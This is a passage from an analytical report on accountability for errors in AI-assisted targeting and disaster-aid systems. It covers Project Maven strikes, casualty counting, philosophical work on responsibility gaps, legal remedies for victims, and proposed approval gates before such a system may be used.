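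The van carried two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they had finished work at an olive press and the cousins were driving him home. According to the military's confidential review, described in NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops saw the van at 11.26 p.m. as it approached a junction where US forces had just fought combatants. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react, on an unlit road. The men ran and came under fire again. Both cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand, and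 surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

If Shabibi's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and an accuracy test would count this as a true positive. But nobody had established who was inside, and the people who had to judge that had about a minute. The detection may still have mattered, because it showed a commander, in the middle of a raid, a van he might otherwise have noticed later or not at all. It is not clear from either account how the detection fits with the troops' own sighting at 11.26.

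A few days after the U.S. raid on Baghdadi, a reporter asked General Kenneth McKenzie, who had commanded the operation, about a wrecked van in news photographs. McKenzie said the van had "displayed hostile intent". In November a Pentagon official said the department had first heard of possible civilian casualties from NPR's reporting. NPR's *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019) came out on 3 December, and the military opened a formal assessment in February 2020. By July it had rejected the claim that its helicopter fire killed civilians.

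According to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), US Central Command classed the men as enemy combatants because the van accelerated after the warning shots and the men then ran towards the compound without raising their hands. The command accepted that they had not opened fire and that it had found no evidence of weapons. Its investigators had spoken to neither Barakat nor the families. Dana Pittard, a retired general who had helped lead the fight against Islamic State, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves from an unknown van, but also that a driver who hears a shot at night may well speed up.

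NPR sued for the documents (NPR, 2021) and received a redacted copy of the review in late 2022. A pilot had taken explosions from the van as a sign of weapons, but the reviewer could not determine what had exploded. The reviewer recommended adding a top-secret annex on the evidence that the men were combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports", but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written one.

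The reviewers had also marked down photographs of the burnt van because they lacked metadata, the time and place details that a phone stores with each picture. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars' staff, points out that social networks and messaging apps remove these details. Airwars had supplied some of the evidence, so its complaint is partly about its own case, but it had found no apparent request for metadata in about 1,300 earlier US reviews. Requiring metadata in every case would rule out most of the evidence a survivor can offer.

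Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review examined whether the troops had acted reasonably given what they knew, but did not properly examine whether they had mistaken civilians for fighters. Such an inquiry can clear everyone involved without finding the error.

In June 2023 the Pentagon told the Zomia Center, which represents Barakat, that it was looking into the group's request to reopen the case. The centre holds receipts showing that he took olives to a press in the days before. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) quotes Central Command as saying it was "nearing the end" of a second review, which would make a final decision on whether the men were civilians. Shabibi reports that more than two years later the military had released no result.

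### Counting deaths from outside

Casualty recorders such as Airwars collect local news, social media posts and witness accounts of each strike, publish a range for the number of deaths, and send the cases to the military. They can establish that someone died, and often who, but rarely why, because they can't see the target file. Their sources also overlap with those of other reports. For example, Airwars' entry on the Barisha deaths quotes NPR's first report, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

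For the 2025 US strikes on Yemen, casualty recorders' counts can be checked against official ones. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the group's counts with the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. The US accepted 80 deaths from a strike on Ras Isa port, where Airwars had recorded at least 84, and five from a strike on a house in Sanaa, where Airwars had recorded three or four. The agreement is close, but it covers only the three incidents the US accepted, out of at least 30 that Airwars documented. Airwars had referred all three to the military.

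Official inquiries can have access to the footage and intelligence, but they mostly examine cases where someone has already made an allegation, and many allegations are not pursued. 1619 Education cites a 2020 study which found that most civilian casualty incidents since the September 2001 attacks had not been investigated. In the war against Islamic State, the US-led coalition acknowledged 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300. According to The Intercept (2019), Africa Command announced in April 2018 that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead. The Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept (2023) published, found that the staff had followed standard procedures.

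Inquiries may also leave out the software. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. His brother identified his remains.

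Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, republished from The Independent, says the military admitted in late 2024 that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. A later review acknowledged only one. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson, asked whether AI had caused the error, first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. A log linking each target to the detections behind it would have answered the question in minutes.

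Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments with outsiders in 2025, according to the Antiwar.com article *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### Somalia before and after Maven

Without a record of which strikes used Maven, researchers can only compare periods. Manson reports that the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that month with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged US strikes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version, gives the counts in the first three rows below. The last row is calculated from those counts.

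| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths tripled, but most of the rise reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher number of deaths per strike. The third row represents roughly nine strikes before and a little over 30 after, and two groups this small could easily differ that much by chance.

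Shabibi describes other changes in 2017. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. The think tank New America separately counted 13 strikes and ground raids in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 by October 2019 (Defense One, 2019). The steepest rise came in 2017, before Maven arrived in December. A "before" period that combines 2016 and 2017 hides this rise.

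It is also unclear how much the software ran afterwards. Kraus writes that the special operators in Somalia at first found it useless and disconnected it, and only later found that it could sometimes help. Some of the 153 strikes probably did not involve the software.

The death counts are inconsistent. The two periods add up to at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, so the minimum for the full campaign is lower than the minimum for part of it. The most likely reason is that the older total covers only declared or likely US strikes while the new analysis covers every alleged one, though Airwars may also have revised its records. A Hiiraan Online analysis of strikes in 2023 warned that Airwars' broad criteria may assign other forces' strikes to the United States. Counting methods can change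 the totals considerably. When Airwars took over the Somali records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, its recount raised the likely death toll from between 10 and 58 to between 71 and 139.

Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it could still have led to some of the extra strikes and be partly responsible for the resulting deaths. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other conflicts, which suggests that early mistakes there received less scrutiny.

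Shabibi also concludes, fairly, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, but the same comparison can't show that AI failed to reduce it. Defenders of Maven rely on untested claims too. Kraus quotes a team member who asserted that the ten civilians killed by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had deployed the software on its drones sooner. To test either side's claim, researchers would need a list of strikes showing which ones a Maven detection prompted, so that they could compare strikes from the same months under the same rules.

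### What an incident database records

Databases of AI incidents try to collect such cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news articles about harm from AI. The OECD labels the monitor's summaries as AI-generated and warns that they do not represent its official views.

At least three OECD entries cover the Minab school strike. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack and classifies the system under object recognition. *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* lists the school strike among the results of AI recommendations and classifies the system under recommenders. *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) attributes more than 160 deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error".

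No public evidence shows that Maven misread an image of the school, and the best-supported cause is an outdated database entry. Someone using the monitor to count recognition failures would still find Minab among them, and could count one strike three times. A contributor to Lawfare argues that the fault lay in how the Defense Department selects targets, whether or not AI was involved. Foreign Policy in Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so AI involvement alone does little to explain why some were mistaken.

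A database built from news articles also misses whatever journalists don't know. Until 2026 no entry could have linked the Barisha deaths to AI, and a family that a poverty map left out is unlikely ever to appear. The entries are useful as a list of articles, which anyone judging a system should check for evidence about cause.

### Who caught what

The last column below gives a judgment on whether the operator already had the evidence of the error or could easily have got it. People who set out to test a system caught most of the aid and damage errors. Survivors, relatives and reporters brought the deaths in Syria and Iraq to light. The warning about Minab came from inside the military and was not acted on.

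| Case | Who noticed first | How | How long it took | Should the operator's own checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, 2020: poor people the phone model would leave out | The researchers who designed the method | Surveys | Before the rural payments began | Yes, and they did, except for people without phones |
| Türkiye, 2023: damaged health facilities missing from two maps | Outside researchers | Ground records and a second look at images | About two years, to publication | Partly: merged and misplaced buildings were visible in the images |
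| Florida, 2024: wrong labels from a shrunken drone image | The researchers running the classifier | They inspected all results before release | Before anyone used the results | Yes, and they did |
| Florida and Missouri, 2026: sound roads marked as damaged | The researchers who built the system | An exercise with mostly intact roads | More than a year and a half after first use in a storm | Yes, with the same test before first use |
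| Somalia, from late 2017: unreliable early Maven detections | Special operators | They tried the software in operations | Not public | Yes, with a trial on local video before deployment |
| Barisha, 2019: three men in a van, whose status the military disputes | The survivor and relatives, then NPR | Interviews, photographs and autopsy reports | Weeks to reach the Pentagon, over six years for Maven's part | Yes: the military had aerial images and could have contacted the survivor |
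| Iraq, 2024: student killed beside a parked car | His brother | He identified the remains | Soon after the strike; the US admission took until late 2024 | Yes for the death; the military says it cannot tell whether AI was used |
| Minab, 2026: school listed as a naval building | An intelligence analyst | Noticed changes at the site | About seven years before the strike, in a note that commanders never saw | Yes, before the strike |

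## Deciding who answers for an error and how victims obtain redress

An audit can find an error without establishing who has to answer for it. If a damage map missed 800 destroyed houses, the image company, the developer and the agency may each truthfully say that the others were partly at fault, while the families from those houses still need help.

"Responsible" also covers several different duties. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of crisis-management technology, lists four failures that can follow once software shapes a decision such as disaster triage: there may be nobody whom others can fairly blame, the people involved may be unable to explain the decision, public bodies may leave citizens without an explanation, or nobody may have been aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An agency that disciplines one analyst has dealt with blame but perhaps none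 of the other failures. Payment is a separate matter, because someone can owe money without being at fault.

### Who could answer

Many people shape a decision that starts from an image. The last column of the table below shows when each can fairly be held responsible for an error. One organisation may appear in several rows, as Microsoft's laboratory does when it trains a model and also publishes the map.

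| Who | What they control | When they should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image supplier | Sharpness, angle and date of the image | They gave a wrong date or hid a defect |
| Labeller | The category given to each example | They ignored clear instructions; if the instructions were vague, their author answers |
| Developer | Training data and tests | They tested on images much like the training images and presented the result as valid anywhere |
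| Vendor | What buyers learn about the product | They left out a known weakness or promised a check the product lacks |
| Keeper of the records | Building outlines or the target database | They had a correction and did not enter it, or gave staff no way to send one |
| Agency that set the threshold | The threshold and the purpose | They never estimated whom it would leave out, or used the map for something nobody had tested |
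| Reviewer | Approval of one case | They had time, a second source and the power to refuse, and approved anyway |
| Commander or minister | Whether to use the system, how fast and with how many staff | They set a pace that ruled out proper checks, or ignored warnings |

### Why blame spreads out or lands on one person

The "problem of many hands" that Bovens describes goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who set it out in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson rejects two simple solutions. The first is to hold the person at the top responsible for everything. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he observes that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer few consequences, and that the gesture often ends the search for others who are responsible. The second is to blame only the organisation, which makes all its members equally guilty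 or equally innocent.

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) holds individuals responsible only if something they did or failed to do helped cause the outcome, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also limits the usual excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone in the office could say it. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible for a subordinate's mistake, an executive need not have foreseen that particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all the options, so an investigator should ask what the options were.

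Thompson also wants investigators to describe the failure narrowly. Asking who killed the pupils at Minab leads to dozens of people, while asking who let analysts record changes in a tool with no link to the target database may lead to one office. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for phrases such as "information was not shared", which do not identify anyone whose job should change. A Pentagon report that concluded the Minab entry "was not updated" would have the same defect.

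Even a thorough inquiry may find only small individual mistakes behind a very large harm. Thompson therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to watch how the organisation works and correct its structure. If they neglect this job, it is clear whom to blame, however many others contributed. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because the best-informed people often depend on the colleagues they should be judging. The Florida drone group had this difficulty, since the people able to spot the bad labels had built the classifier.

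In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others are treating "bugs" as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and owning software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply her list to machine learning. A supplier can use a published error rate as an excuse in the same way as bugs. If it reports 80% recall, it may treat every complaint about a missed house as part of the 20% it said the system would miss.

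Blame can also fall on whoever was closest to the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but the moral version protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to the summary published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that operators take more than their share of the blame when a human-machine team fails, but share the credit when it succeeds. It also describes the opposite habit, "moral outsourcing", in which decision-makers use a seemingly objective recommendation to distance themselves from the result. Both can happen in the same case, for example when a minister blames the software but the reviewer who clicked "approve" is reprimanded.

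The reviewer has a defence under Thompson's second test, because someone with six minutes, one old image and no authority to refuse could hardly have acted otherwise. That defence does not extend to the person who set the caseload, who could have acted differently.

Blame also depends on the facts, which can stay in dispute for decades. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the Vincennes overruled a combat system that was right about the Iranian airliner. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the system had given the airliner a fighter's icon and that the crew deferred to it. The crew is mainly to blame under the first account, but much of the blame shifts to whoever designed the display under the second.

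### Can a learning system leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers think a search for the responsible person can fail even with perfect records. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, which means being able to predict what it will do. A manual normally passes control from the maker to the user. If a candle burns down a house during ordinary use, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that keeps changing its own rules in use has no such manual. Its maker cannot foresee what it will do and its user cannot control it, so he concludes that blaming either would be unjust.

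One of Matthias's examples is a classifier that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, intended for places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause them distress. Matthias concludes that the programmer did the best thing possible and cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms if the classifier's limits were clear beforehand.

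The example weakens his argument, because somebody chose which error the patients would suffer and somebody decided to use the software where no expert could check it. Matthias grants in a footnote that society accepts such risky technology because it expects the benefits to be greater. Others can ask the people who made that decision to defend it. Besides, many image classifiers, such as models trained on HASTE, do not learn while in use. Nobody can predict such a model's answer for a particular house, but inspectors can estimate how many houses it will get wrong. His argument is stronger when developers keep changing a model, as Maven's did in 90-day cycles, because the last test's results may no longer apply to the current version. Even then, somebody is responsible for allowing the new version into use without testing it again.

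In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the programmers are not at fault if they warned buyers that the aircraft might choose wrongly, or if it has learned things they could not foresee. The officer who launched it did not choose to bomb those soldiers, and punishing the machine would mean nothing unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can choose whom to kill but cannot bear the blame for it. He holds that a just war requires someone to answer for every death, so using these weapons would be wrong.

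Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached that point. He likened them to artillery, where the officer who fires accepts that a shell may land off target. He also accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for now. But he describes another case, which fits Maven much better than the aircraft does, of a pilot who relies on software that uses icons to mark other planes as friend or foe. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot can still answer for an attack if the icon is wrong. Part of the answer is that another person accepted the icons' error rate, and a good record would name that person.

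### Holding the people who deploy it to account

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that Sparrow's responsibility gap applies to killer robots. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, however close the learner is to passing the test, and commanders who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow. In the same way, they argue, whoever sends out an almost competent machine is responsible for its unjust killings, and that usually includes senior officers and politicians.

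Simpson and Müller propose a "tolerance level", the reliability that a weapon must reach in stated conditions. Public authorities set the level, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only in those conditions. If the weapon kills a civilian, the engineers are to blame if it performed worse than required, the commander if he or she used it outside those conditions, and the authorities if nobody regulated it. A weapon can also meet its level and still kill a civilian, in which case there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than a force of human soldiers would, and if the risk is as low as the technology allows. No one has published a tolerance level for Maven or a comparison of its risk to civilians with that of human soldiers, so nobody can yet use their argument to excuse its errors.

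Suppose an agency accepts that a damage map may miss up to 20% of 4,000 destroyed houses, and an audit estimates that it missed 780. The map is within that limit, so under this theory nobody is to blame for the misses. If the audit had estimated 1,200, someone would be to blame for about 400, but nobody could say which 400. A family that had to prove fault before getting help could therefore never do so. Simpson and Müller separate blame from payment with the example of a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. Its maker may be right to sell it and still owe those patients compensation.

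Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Families would at least know whom to ask. But accepting responsibility means little if it becomes the ritual Thompson describes, so the person should also agree in advance to face questions from an outside body and to accept a stated penalty.

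Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, blames the Minab strike on how the Pentagon chooses targets, not on AI. Her 2026 article notes that US forces hit a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and an aid worker's family in Kabul in 2021 without anyone blaming a language model. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians, so taking more care need not make them less effective.

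The evidence mostly supports Crootof, since the database entry was wrong long before the campaign. But she wrote in April, months before officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to catch outdated entries. Somebody gave them that idea or failed to correct it, and if it was the supplier, then the supplier shares responsibility with the Pentagon.

### Sharing liability with the vendor

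The best reason to involve vendors is that they may know things the user can't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the organisation using a system may be unaware of its risks because suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons, or do not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also appear only when parts from several suppliers work together. The article proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, without reducing the user's own share. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on interviews with engineers, warns that people otherwise take responsibility only for the component they directly control.

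Palantir's reply after Minab, that it was not responsible for the underlying data, fits that pattern but may still be fair. The Defense Intelligence Agency controlled the entry, and nobody has shown that Palantir knew it was out of date. The company's position looks weaker on whether it could have prevented the harm. After the strike, it took part in changes that let Maven flag doubtful entries. This suggests that it could have offered them earlier, although the military would have had to want them and supply the data.

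A US court might now hear part of such a dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) describes Hencely v. Fluor, which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three in April 2026. Winston Hencely, a soldier, sued the military contractor Fluor for poor supervision after one of its employees injured him in a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan in 2016. Under a 1988 ruling, Boyle v. United Technologies, contractors have a defence when someone sues them for doing what the government told them to do. The court declined to extend this defence to a contractor accused of breaking the government's instructions. It did not decide whether Fluor was negligent, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

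The Federal Tort Claims Act generally lets people sue the US government, but not over combat in wartime. If a contractor's targeting software did what the government ordered, the contractor can rely on the Boyle defence, and victims may have nobody to sue. If the software lacked a function that the contract required, the defence should fail. Victims would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm, and families abroad may face other obstacles that a US soldier did not. Three dissenting justices feared that such suits would expose secret documents and interfere with the conduct of war. For a family trying to find out why a missile hit a school, access to those documents may be much of the reason to sue. Congress could restore the defence or narrow it further by law.

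Crootof writes that military contractors are indemnified, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. If the government has agreed to cover a company's losses, a successful suit would bring the victim money but give the company little reason to improve.

Rethinking SLIC, an article on liability for robots, describes rules under which each defendant owes the victim full damages and the defendants then divide the amount among themselves. This helps victims, who don't have to find out whether the training data or the threshold caused their loss. But it could also make a small developer pay for a ministry's reckless threshold, and people who publish free damage maps might stop. A fairer rule for free maps would make publishers liable for false or missing test results, and agencies liable for any use beyond what the tests covered. A warning in a manual should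 not be enough to protect a vendor that knows its users believe something else.

### What victims can do now

| Remedy | What the victim must show | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and reassessment in a cash programme | That the household meets the rules | The agency or charity | People who never heard of the decision do not complain |
| Appeal against refused disaster aid | That the home has damage the programme covers | The agency that refused | Open only to those who applied |
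| Voluntary payment by armed forces | That a civilian suffered harm | The force that caused it | No duty to pay |
| Claim between states | That the attack broke international law | The states, or a court both accept | Individuals do not bring the claim |
| War-crimes trial | That a named person acted wilfully | A criminal court | Excludes honest mistakes and may bring no money |

In a cash programme, a complaint is useful only if it leads staff to new evidence, because running the same map or phone model again will give the same answer. Togo's programme could have sent interviewers with a questionnaire to people its phone model had rejected, since the questionnaire method missed fewer poor people in the researchers' simulations. The complaint line must also accept people outside the chosen areas, who never received a decision. Each upheld complaint costs money, so an agency that has already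 promised its whole budget cannot pay the people it wrongly excluded.

In the United States, the Stafford Act, the law behind FEMA's payments, has long given applicants for disaster aid 60 days to appeal and the agency 90 days to decide. A family can send in photographs or a builder's estimate, which may show damage inside a house whose roof looked sound from above. But the family can't tell which evidence would answer the refusal unless it knows that an image was the reason. Ninety days is also a long wait for a family living under a tarpaulin. A charity such as GiveDirectly owes nobody a payment, so it need not offer an appeal.

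*Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* describes the American system for compensating civilians harmed by US forces abroad as the most extensive available, but the system has a "combat exclusion". A family may have a claim if an army lorry kills a relative on an ordinary road, but not if an air strike does. Commanders can still make a voluntary payment without admitting fault. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, which killed at least 42 people, the military paid about $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. At that rate, the 156 deaths in the Minab prosecutor's count would cost $936,000, roughly half the price of one Tomahawk missile. If errors cost so little, a command has little financial reason to check its lists.

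Claims between states can involve far larger sums, but the people harmed do not control them. Reisman (2013) calls compensation under the law of armed conflict "depersonalized" because the claim does not belong to the injured person. News Central TV's *Iran Demands Reparations Over Minab School Attack* reports that Iran renewed its demand for reparations five months after the strike. The families also have a civil case in Tehran, and *'They never came home'* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports its first hearing in late November. A judgment may put their testimony on record, but it is unlikely to bring money from the US government.

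### Why a wrong database rarely leads to a conviction

War crimes require wilful conduct, which Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* means intent or recklessness. She thinks nobody should face criminal liability without one of them. At Minab, the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not choose the targets, and the officers who approved the target may have seen only an entry for a naval compound. The US military as a whole knew enough to doubt the entry, but to convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove what that person knew and intended, and cannot add up what different people knew.

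To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need evidence that someone saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway, such as a message, a dismissed warning or a log showing that an officer opened the newer image. The attacking military holds all of this evidence. An official who never looked may be easier to defend than one who looked and hesitated, which gives officials a reason not to check. Under Thompson's rule that negligent ignorance is no excuse, an official who negligently failed to look would still be morally to blame, but criminal law mostly doesn't apply that rule.

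Amnesty International (2026) wrote in March that failing to identify the building as a school would indicate gross negligence. People can be grossly negligent without noticing any risk, so gross negligence alone would not meet Crootof's test. The UN mission found recklessness, but on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal court applies. An attack can also be unlawful without any individual having committed a crime. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the strike unlawful and asked the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility, publish the findings and prosecute anyone responsible for war crimes. States must take all feasible precautions to verify their targets, and a state that fails to do so can owe reparations even if no officer was reckless. When the error comes from an outdated database, a claim against the state is therefore more promising than a prosecution.

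The number of targets matters too. In the earlier illustration, about 3.4% of the entries on a list were out of date after seven years. For *n* targets from that list:

chance that at least one is outdated = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^*n*

An officer who approves one target has a 3.4% chance of making an error. The chance of at least one error rises to 50% for 20 targets and 97% for 100. A commander who knew how old the entries were and approved 100 strikes without fresh checks could be almost sure that at least one would hit the wrong building, without knowing which. A court might still not find the commander reckless about a particular school. But by Thompson's standard, knowing that such mistakes were probable is enough for blame, so the commander could fairly be removed from the post without being a criminal.

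In 2016 US Central Command announced that it had disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz strike but brought no criminal charges, because the crew had not known that the building was a hospital.

### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof (2022), in a later article also called *War Torts*, calls this a built-in gap in the law. Individuals may face trial for wilful crimes and states owe reparations for unlawful acts, but no one is liable for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians suffer it. She proposes an international system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the person harmed can claim compensation. Victims would receive formal recognition and some money. Armed forces would have a standing reason to avoid accidents, which a careless leader would find harder to remove than a Pentagon policy.

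The chapter on compensation for civilian casualties similarly uses liability theory to argue for compensating all civilian victims, whether or not the attacker was negligent, particularly when a powerful state fights a much weaker one. *Tort Liability in Warfare* argues that ordinary domestic law could already cover wrongful harm in combat, and that only unconvincing policy choices protect states from paying.

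If payment did not require proof of fault, the Minab families would not have to wait for a report that the Pentagon has withheld, because the United States fired the missile and nobody disputes that the children were civilians. Barisha would remain difficult because the military disputes whether the men in the van were civilians, and a no-fault scheme would still have to decide that. The scheme would also have to decide who pays when an enemy hides weapons among houses, and the states that carry out most air strikes would have to agree to be bound by it.

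Accountability is also at risk if a government can pay quickly without admitting anything, because it may treat the payment as the end of the matter. The families would have money but no explanation, and the faulty entry would stay in the database. Payment should therefore not depend on an inquiry or replace one.

### One damage map, worked through

Take again the town with 4,000 destroyed buildings, where the map flagged 3,500 buildings, 300 of them still standing, and missed 800 destroyed ones. Suppose one household lives in each building and the relief agency pays $1,000 to each flagged household. Before the storm season, the agency could have assigned the errors like this:

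| Error | Who signs off the risk | Who can halt use | Who explains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, old image or wrong outline | Head of mapping | Any map analyst, for the affected area | Head of mapping | Agency |
| Map misses more than 20% of destroyed houses | Developer for the test result, relief director for relying on it | Outside inspector | Relief director | Agency, which recovers the money if the test result was false |
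| Map misses houses within the accepted 20% | Relief director | Relief director | Relief director | Agency |
| Reviewer passes an obvious mistake | Head of review, who sets the caseload | Any reviewer, for that case | Head of review | Agency |
| Household in a standing building gets money | Relief director | Relief director | Relief director, to the auditor | Agency, which does not reclaim it |

The agency pays first in every row, so a family never has to work out whose mistake it was. This requires a reserve. Payments to the flagged households cost $3.5 million, and paying the 800 missed ones would cost another $800,000. If only a quarter of the missed families complained, the agency would spend $200,000 and might conclude that it had set aside too much. It should use the remaining $600,000 to send inspectors to the unflagged streets. The 300 mistaken payments cost $300,000, but trying to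 reclaim them would punish people for the agency's error and make others afraid to accept help.

The outside inspector needs a rule for when to suspend the map, because stopping it in the middle of an emergency will be unpopular. The inspector could visit 100 unflagged buildings at random. If the map performs as promised, about 12 of them will be destroyed, and the chance of finding 20 or more is only about 2%. Finding that many would suggest that the map had missed about 1,300 houses, and the inspector would then suspend it. A single sample of 100 would catch a map that bad only a little over half the time, so the visits should continue even if the first sample finds fewer than 20. During a suspension, households already flagged could still receive their money while crews went street by street.

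Brian Hudson proposes a stop rule for military AI in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. Commanders would object that an enemy could invent casualties to trigger a suspension, so the rule would depend heavily on who judges the evidence and how quickly.

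If a crew passed a collapsed house where someone was still alive, a thousand dollars is not enough. The relief director should also answer questions from an ombudsman who did not help choose the map. The director should bring the signed assignment, the image, the score and the order of visits. Every post in the table also needs a named deputy and a written handover, because directors leave and families may take months to learn that software ranked their street.

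## Deciding whether a system may be used

The relief agency in the last example could assign responsibility for errors in advance because someone had decided, before the storm season, what the map was for and how many houses it might miss. Few of the organisations described so far have published a decision of that kind. An approving official can make one by setting a series of gates, or conditions that a system must meet before anyone acts on its output. A strong result at one gate doesn't make up for a failure at another. For example, a classifier that finds 95% of military vehicles is still dangerous if it reads seven-year-old images.

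### Seven gates

| Gate | Evidence that passes it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and threshold | A signed page that names the decision, the area, the threshold and the highest acceptable error rate, dated before anyone saw the test results | Someone reuses a map of storm debris to choose which households get repair grants |
| Test in the place of use | Results on local cases from people who did not build the system, split by region and group | Togo ranked its cantons with a model trained on neighbouring countries and could check the ranking only roughly |
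| Dated inputs | The date of the newest evidence behind each entry, and a block on entries that are too old | The Minab entry, which staff reviewed several times without updating |
| Workable review | A timed trial in which reviewers catch planted errors at the planned workload | Reviewers who can properly check 400 cases a shift receive 1,000 |
| Monitoring | Staff and money for random checks of unflagged cases, and a log linking each action to the output behind it | The US military could not tell whether AI had helped to choose the target that killed a student in Iraq |
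| Named responsibility | A name, a deputy and a signature for each risk | A form signed by "the project team" |
| Stopping rule | A number or event that suspends the system, a person who can order it, and a fallback that staff have practised | Nobody in the office remembers how to do the work without the software |

The date on the purpose page matters because officials who have already seen the results can choose the threshold that makes the system look best. If staff try twenty thresholds on the same 100 houses, part of the best one's advantage is luck. They can avoid this by using half the test cases to choose the threshold and reporting the error rate on the other half. The page should also say what the approval does not cover, such as using a map to refuse payments when it was tested and approved only for setting the order of visits.

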